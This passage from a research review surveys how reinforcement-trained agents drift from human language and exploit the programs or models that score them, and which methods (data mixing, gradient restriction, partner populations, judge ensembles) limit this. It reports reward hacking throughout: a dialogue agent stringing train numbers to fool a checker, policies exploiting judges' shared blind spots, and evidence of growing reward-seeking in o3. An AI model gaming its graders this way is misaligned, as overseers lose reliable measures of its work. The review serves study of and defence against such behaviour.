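The part that chooses a code, $p(z\mid c)$, and the writer both learn from people first. After that, the reward changes only the choice of code, and the writer stays frozen. In the negotiation game, a code had ten parts with 20 possible values each, which allowed about ten trillion codes.

The clearest results come from MultiWoz, a collection of dialogues in which an assistant helps people with tasks such as booking trains. A script checks whether the assistant gave the user what they asked for.

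| Agent | Success | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, supervised | 61.0% | 3.98 | 18.9 |
| Word by word, reward-trained | 79.1% | 17.11 | 1.4 |
| Latent actions, supervised | 57.4% | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| Latent actions, reward-trained | 79.2% | 5.22 | 12.8 |

The word-by-word agent had learned to exploit the script by stringing together train numbers and dates. One supervised update for every hundred reward updates made its output readable again but reduced its success. The agent with latent actions got the same score in ordinary English. That score comes from the script the other agent exploited, so it is weak evidence that people would find the agent more helpful.

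Zhao and colleagues also used the game of dividing books, hats and balls. Their word-by-word agent was trained on the four-to-one schedule, but it used only five different messages across all test negotiations, and its perplexity rose from 5.23 to 8.23. Perplexity rose only slightly with the same schedule in Lewis and colleagues' experiment, so a ratio that works in one implementation can fail in another. The agent with latent actions used 202 different messages and won nearly as many points as the word-by-word agent (7.27 against 7.61). But it trained with a frozen simulator as its partner, so its strategy may have overfitted, as He and colleagues' did.

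A frozen writer is reliable only for codes similar to those it was trained on. When Zhao and colleagues used continuous numbers as codes, reward training was often unstable. They suspect the policy was choosing codes far from any in the writer's training.

### When fixed sentences change their meaning

A model can change how it interprets messages even when their wording is fixed, as "Mike has a hat" showed. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) studies this in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build armies. One model, the instructor, picks from the 500 most common commands that human players had written, and another, the executor, carries out the command. Both learn from human games and then train together to win. The grammar of the commands can't deteriorate, but the executor can learn to treat "build a swordman" as an order for something else.

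The researchers first analysed a game with only two commands, "push red" and "push blue". The instructor sees a triangle or a square, and the pair earns a reward if the executor pushes red for the triangle and blue for the square. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor says "push red" for the triangle and "push blue" for the square, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor follows a command in its ordinary sense. Semantic drift means that $\theta_E$ starts above ½ and ends below it. Training changes the two probabilities at the rates

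$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt}=\theta_E-\tfrac12,\qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt}=\theta_I-\tfrac12.$$

Adding the two equations shows that $\theta_I+\theta_E$ always moves away from 1, rising if it starts above 1 and falling if it starts below. If the executor follows commands correctly 70 per cent of the time but the instructor chooses the right command only 20 per cent of the time, the sum starts at 0.9, so the pair settles on the reversed code, in which "push red" means blue. The executor began with the ordinary meaning and lost it by adapting to a bad instructor.

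When a second task has the opposite rewards and its own instructor but shares the executor, the executor's rate of change becomes $\theta_{I1}-\theta_{I2}$, the difference between the two instructors' habits. If both instructors start out the same, their influence on the executor cancels at first. The difference then grows at a rate of $2\theta_E-1$, which is positive as long as the executor starts above ½, so the executor can only move towards the ordinary meaning. Jacob and colleagues prove that drift never occurs in this case, however bad the instructors are at first. The proof covers only this small game, in which the two tasks have exactly opposite rewards.

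Researchers created new tasks in MiniRTS by changing which units beat which. One executor trained under the original rules alone, and another trained under three sets of rules with three instructors. The researchers gave both executors commands to build particular units and added up the probabilities of building the wrong one. The total was 2.98 after training on one task and 1.98 after training on three. "Swordman" was among the words whose meaning shifted most, because spearmen were slightly stronger and misreading the command could help win the game.

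They also paired each executor with an instructor that had only imitated people. The three-task executor won 60.7 per cent of these games and the one-task executor 48.4 per cent, but the three-task executor had played three times as many games in training. With equal training, the one-task executor won 59.2 per cent. With three other unfamiliar instructors, the three-task executor still led the equally trained one-task executor by 2.4 to 4.2 points. Varied tasks seem to reduce drift, but much of the apparent benefit in these games came from extra practice.

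### Data mixing in current training

The evidence that these methods prevent drift comes mainly from small models, many with a single recurrent layer. Recent experiments with language models mostly test whether related methods prevent forgetting.

Adding ordinary text to reward training is an established practice, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022 to limit the drop in public benchmark scores that reward training caused. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it on a 0.76-billion-parameter model learning to solve mathematics problems. Up to 5 per cent of the training text came from a general collection of web pages, mathematics, code and worked reasoning. For comparison, another model trained on the same collection before reward training instead of during it.

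Mixing in general text preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. After reward training, the model predicted unseen text from the general collection better than before, while the comparison model predicted it worse. Its accuracy on science questions also generally improved. Mathematics accuracy hardly changed, but coding accuracy fell as the share of general text rose. Song and colleagues also tried KL penalties of several strengths. None matched mixing overall, and the strongest substantially reduced mathematics performance.

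These experiments used a program to check the answers, so they don't test whether mixing would stop a policy from exploiting a judge. Mixing also has drawbacks that depend on the text. In a separate test with a 124-million-parameter model, adding pretraining text during reward training usually made the model worse at the puzzles it was learning to solve.

Supervised examples can themselves cause forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama and Qwen models forgot less under reinforcement learning than under supervised training. The researchers attribute this to the model learning from its own current outputs rather than to the KL penalty. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds supervised examples to reinforcement learning but freezes the weights most important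 to what the model has learned from the reward, so that the examples don't erase it.

Seeded iterated learning also uses a model's own outputs, since the student imitates a recent copy of itself. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, use a similar idea without reward, training a model on outputs from its own earlier checkpoints. The model forgot less than with ordinary supervised training, but more than with reinforcement learning. Imitating a recent copy therefore looks promising for larger models, but the experiment had no judge or partner for the model to drift towards.

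A newer way to restrict the reward acts on the weights directly and doesn't need a separate writer. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, first train a model briefly on clean supervised examples and find the main directions in which this changes each layer's output. During reward training, they replace each gradient $G$ with

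$$G'=U\Lambda U^{\top}G,$$

where the columns of $U$ are those directions and $\Lambda$ gives more weight to the more important ones. The reward can then change the model only along directions that the clean examples also used.

Deng and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and mathematics problems with a planted loophole. After two passes through the data, the model's reward on problems without the loophole was zero with ordinary training and between 0.51 and 0.53 with the restriction. Gradient regularisation, which had worked well against Ackermann and colleagues' judge, also ended at zero. Restricting training to a single direction prevented full exploitation for all 400 steps, but allowing five or ten directions held off the hacking for only about 200. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary. The loophole was in the training problems, so we don't yet know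 whether clean examples could also steer a policy away from a judge's errors.

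## Do more varied partners and judges prevent private conventions?

Varying a policy's partners or judges can also prevent drift, but only if they really differ from one another. If only one listener takes "piano" to mean "sofa", a speaker that calls a sofa a "piano" will fail with every other listener, so a speaker that meets many listeners has a reason to keep saying "sofa". Likewise, a trick that fools one judge may not fool another.

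### Cross-play

Cross-play tests for private conventions without human participants. Researchers train the same kind of agent several times from different random starts, then pair agents from different runs. If agents do well with their own training partners but badly with agents from other runs, the agents in different runs have probably developed different conventions.

The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game with five colours and five ranks. The players try to lay out each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on the other players' hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a private convention in which the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card". A partner from another training run, or a person, would take it as a hint about which cards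 are blue and might play the wrong one. Three such mistakes end the game with a score of zero.

A good cross-play score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because runs that share code and settings may all learn the same odd habit, and cross-play between them wouldn't reveal it. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how much such implementation details affect methods for coordinating with unfamiliar partners.

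### Self-play agents in a shared kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested self-play agents with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for a shared reward. One agent trained in self-play, another in a population of three, and a third with a model that imitated people, built from a small set of recorded games.

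The self-play and population agents did very well with copies of themselves or their training partners, but much worse with a model of a human player. The researchers then had 60 people each play with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both of the others in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage over the self-play agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01) when the researchers excluded games in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking, but fell just short of significance (p = 0.06) with those games included.

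The self-play agents' habits help explain the difference. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and stood waiting there for soup while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. These habits caused no problems in training because the agents' partners had them too.

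Self-play causes less trouble in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent plans for the opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but the opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In their cooperative example, the agent expects its partner to help it get 8 points, but the partner makes a different choice and both get 1.

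### Populations of partners

The partners don't have to imitate people if they are varied enough. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents separately in self-play and saved each one at three points: before training, when it had reached half its final reward, and at the end. A new agent then learned to cook with all 96 saved versions, which stayed frozen. They call this method Fictitious Co-Play.

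In games with 114 people, teams delivered more soup with the new agent than with a self-play agent, an agent from a co-trained population of 32, or an agent trained with a human model (p < 0.001 for each). People also preferred the new agent to all three, though the preference over the agent trained with the human model was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). That human model was trained on half of five recorded games per kitchen, so an agent trained with a better one might have performed better.

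The next table shows how much the mix of partners mattered. It gives the average number of deliveries with three kinds of unfamiliar partner.

| Partners in training | Model of a human player | Other self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at all three stages | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained agents with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

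The variety of training partners mattered more than their number. An agent trained with four self-play agents, each saved at three stages, made 8.4 deliveries with the human model, while one trained with 32 experts made 4.7. Increasing the population from 32 to 128 added almost nothing. The co-trained population also had 32 members, but agents that learn together for a shared reward tend to end up playing the same way, as Strouse and colleagues explain. A large population can therefore share a single private convention if its members all adapt to one another.

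Separately trained partners can also share the same gap. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Every self-play agent learns to make onion soup, so an agent trained with them never works with a partner that prefers tomato soup. When a person starts a tomato soup, the agent spoils it. Adding more agents trained on the same reward wouldn't help, because they would learn to make onion soup too.

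Researchers have since tried to create variety deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains agents to have conventions that work badly with one another's. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with an agent trained on these conventions than with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). Researchers can also vary the kitchen layouts, which Carroll and colleagues had suggested might require an agent to learn more general ways of cooperating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both layouts and partners. In a study with 73 participants and two kitchens, it reports better coordination with people than earlier methods.

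### Removing arbitrary choices

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, make private conventions useless during training instead of collecting more partners. They illustrate this with a game where you and a stranger each choose one of ten levers. If you choose the same lever, you each score its value, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

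Two agents trained together will settle on one of the 1-point levers. These levers are interchangeable, so an agent from another run will probably choose a different one, and the expected payoff when the two are paired is 1/9, or about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with an unfamiliar partner because it is the only one that both players can single out.

Other-Play finds such choices by changing the training objective. Let $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the average score of two players with policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and let $\phi$ be a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. Self-play maximises $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$, whereas Other-Play maximises

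$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big],$$

where the average is over all such relabellings, each equally likely. In the lever game, always choosing a particular 1-point lever scores 0.11 on this objective, and choosing the 0.9 lever scores 0.9.

In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, which gives 5! = 120 relabellings. During training, each agent sees the colours shuffled in its own way, so one agent's blue may be the other's green. A convention such as "blue means play your leftmost card" then fails most of the time. Hu and colleagues report that agents trained this way scored higher than self-play agents when paired with agents from other runs and, in a preliminary test, with people.

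The method requires a list of the game's symmetries, and some arbitrary conventions may not correspond to any of them. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) widens the list to include transformations that preserve the average score of the best self-play policies, even if they change the game. Eleven of these transformations improved cross-play in Hanabi, and they helped agents trained in ordinary self-play more than the colour symmetries did.

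Other-Play can't preserve English by itself. In the earlier game with five objects and five words, all 120 codes are relabellings of one another. Other-Play is designed to ignore such differences in labelling, so it doesn't favor the English code. People know that "dog" means a dog because they share a history of using the word, and the rules of the game don't include that history.

### Diplomacy

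In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory but need one another's help to win it. Researchers often study a version without messages, in which players can cooperate only through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned this version entirely through self-play. DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant, but with seven players its success depended on who the other six players were.

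A single agent trained on human games lost by a wide margin to six copies of DORA, while a single copy of DORA did no better than average against six agents trained on human games. DORA and the agents trained on human games had learned very different ways of playing, each of which worked well among players who shared it.

Keeping the agent close to human play reduced this problem. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) adds a KL penalty to the agent's search before each move, penalizing divergence from a model trained to imitate human play. With a small penalty, the agent scored about 5 per cent higher than with ordinary search and predicted human moves about 6 per cent more accurately. With a penalty 100 times larger, it predicted human moves as well as the imitation model and played much better.

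*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) extends the penalty to self-play training. Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with people, including experts. Both averaged a higher score than every person who played more than two games.

The penalty has worked less consistently in chatbot training, probably because a chatbot can raise its score by fooling the judge. In Diplomacy, the rules determine who wins, so the penalty only has to steer the agent towards one of many workable ways of playing.

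### Many listeners

Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, applied the population idea to dialogue between agents that ask and answer questions about a scene. They argue that people keep to a common language, even when a private code would be more efficient, because they have to talk to many others. The researchers therefore had each agent talk to and learn from several others. Human evaluators found the resulting dialogue more relevant and coherent, and the agents did the task as well as before.

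This is encouraging, but the agents were all learning. A new usage can still spread through a community, though more slowly than in a pair because each agent meets it less often. The co-trained cooks in Strouse and colleagues' experiment are a reason to expect that a community could eventually drift together. Frozen listeners trained separately on human data are a safer choice because they can't adopt a new usage.

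Wang and colleagues used several listeners to fix the problem described earlier, in which a speaker learned strings that made one frozen listener confident without good reason. In an invented example with three pictures, the training listener assigns the right picture a probability of 98 per cent when given a meaningless string and 90 per cent when given an ordinary caption. The speaker's loss is −ln 0.98 = 0.02 for the string and −ln 0.90 = 0.11 for the caption, so training favours the string.

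If two more listeners join, and the string makes each 98 per cent sure of a different wrong picture, the average probability for the right picture falls to (0.98 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3 = 0.33, and the loss rises to 1.10. The caption's loss stays at 0.11 if all three listeners understand it, so the speaker now does better with English. Wang and colleagues found that their group of listeners was better calibrated, meaning that its confidence was closer to its accuracy. Speakers trained with the group avoided semantic drift and did well with new listeners.

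The fix works only if the listeners disagree about meaningless text. If all three had made the same confident mistake, the average would have been 0.98 and the string would again have scored highest.

### Several judges

The same condition applies to judges of quality. Suppose three judges each wrongly accept a certain flaw 10 per cent of the time, and an answer is rewarded only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, all three accept a flawed answer only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If their errors coincide, all three accept it 10 per cent of the time, so adding the second and third judges doesn't reduce the error rate.

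Real judges are likely to fall somewhere in between. If half of each judge's errors come from a blind spot they all share, about 5 per cent of flawed answers will get past all three. Adding judges with the same blind spot can't reduce that share below 5 per cent, and training will push the policy towards answers that exploit the blind spot.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine the scores of several reward models. The simplest takes the average, another takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a penalty from the average when the models disagree. If one answer scores 5, 5 and 5 and another scores 10, 4 and 1, both average 5, but the second and third methods favour the first answer because its lowest score is higher and the models agree on it.

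Almost every combination did better than a single reward model when scored by an outside gold model. When the policy wrote many answers and the reward models picked the best, the cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, but averaging did when a quarter of the training labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. This evaluation can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the reward models.

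Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared two sources of variety in groups of reward models. Some groups started from the same pretrained model and varied only the random seed used for fine-tuning, while others used models with different pretraining seeds. Both kinds beat a single reward model, and the groups with separate pretraining generalised better. But the policy could still exploit some errors that every member made, and separate pretraining is expensive.

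### How often models make the same mistake

Using models from different companies is an easier way to get variety, but these models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using public results for 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. Agreement was substantial, and higher between models that shared a developer or other features. It was also higher between more accurate models, so replacing weak judges with strong ones may reduce the number of errors but make the remaining errors more alike.

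Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), examines 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. Every model was wrong on the same 160 questions. If the models had been guessing among the nine wrong options, about 23 per cent of them would have chosen the most popular one. On seven of the 160, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. The answer key may be wrong on some of these questions, which would make the models' mistakes look more alike than they are.

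*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on average, 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 99.6 per cent of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

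These studies tested how models answer questions, not how they grade answers, but a judge without an answer key may accept a mistake it would have made itself. In Zhou's test of grading, errors often got past judges from all three model families. A panel is still worth using if it is affordable, since it catches errors that only one judge makes. A judge with different information, such as the correct answer or the result of running the code, is likely to add more than another language model reading the same text.

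### A strategy that works with every judge

Even if the judges made completely different errors, the policy could still use the reward-seeking strategy described earlier. Højmark and colleagues point out that this strategy works under almost any reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

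As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a policy trains for 100 steps, and each step that rewards a habit multiplies its odds by 1.1. A quirk that exploits one judge starts with odds of 1 to 1,000, and the general habit of working out what the judge rewards starts at 1 to 10,000.

| Training | Odds of the quirk after 100 steps | Odds of the general habit after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
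| One judge throughout | 13.8 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Ten judges in turn, only one of which likes the quirk | 0.003 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

With one judge, the quirk ends up ten times as likely as the general habit. With ten judges, the quirk earns reward in only ten of the 100 steps and stays rare, while the general habit earns reward in all of them. *Physics of RL* similarly concludes from a toy model that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start.

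The adaptable cooks learned a similar skill, since they had to detect what their partner was doing and adapt to it. That was desirable because the cook and its partner had the same goal, whereas a judge may reward something that people don't want.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found a large increase over one training run of o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, but did not find the effect. Neither experiment compared varied training with narrow training, so they don't show whether using more judges makes a policy more likely to seek reward.
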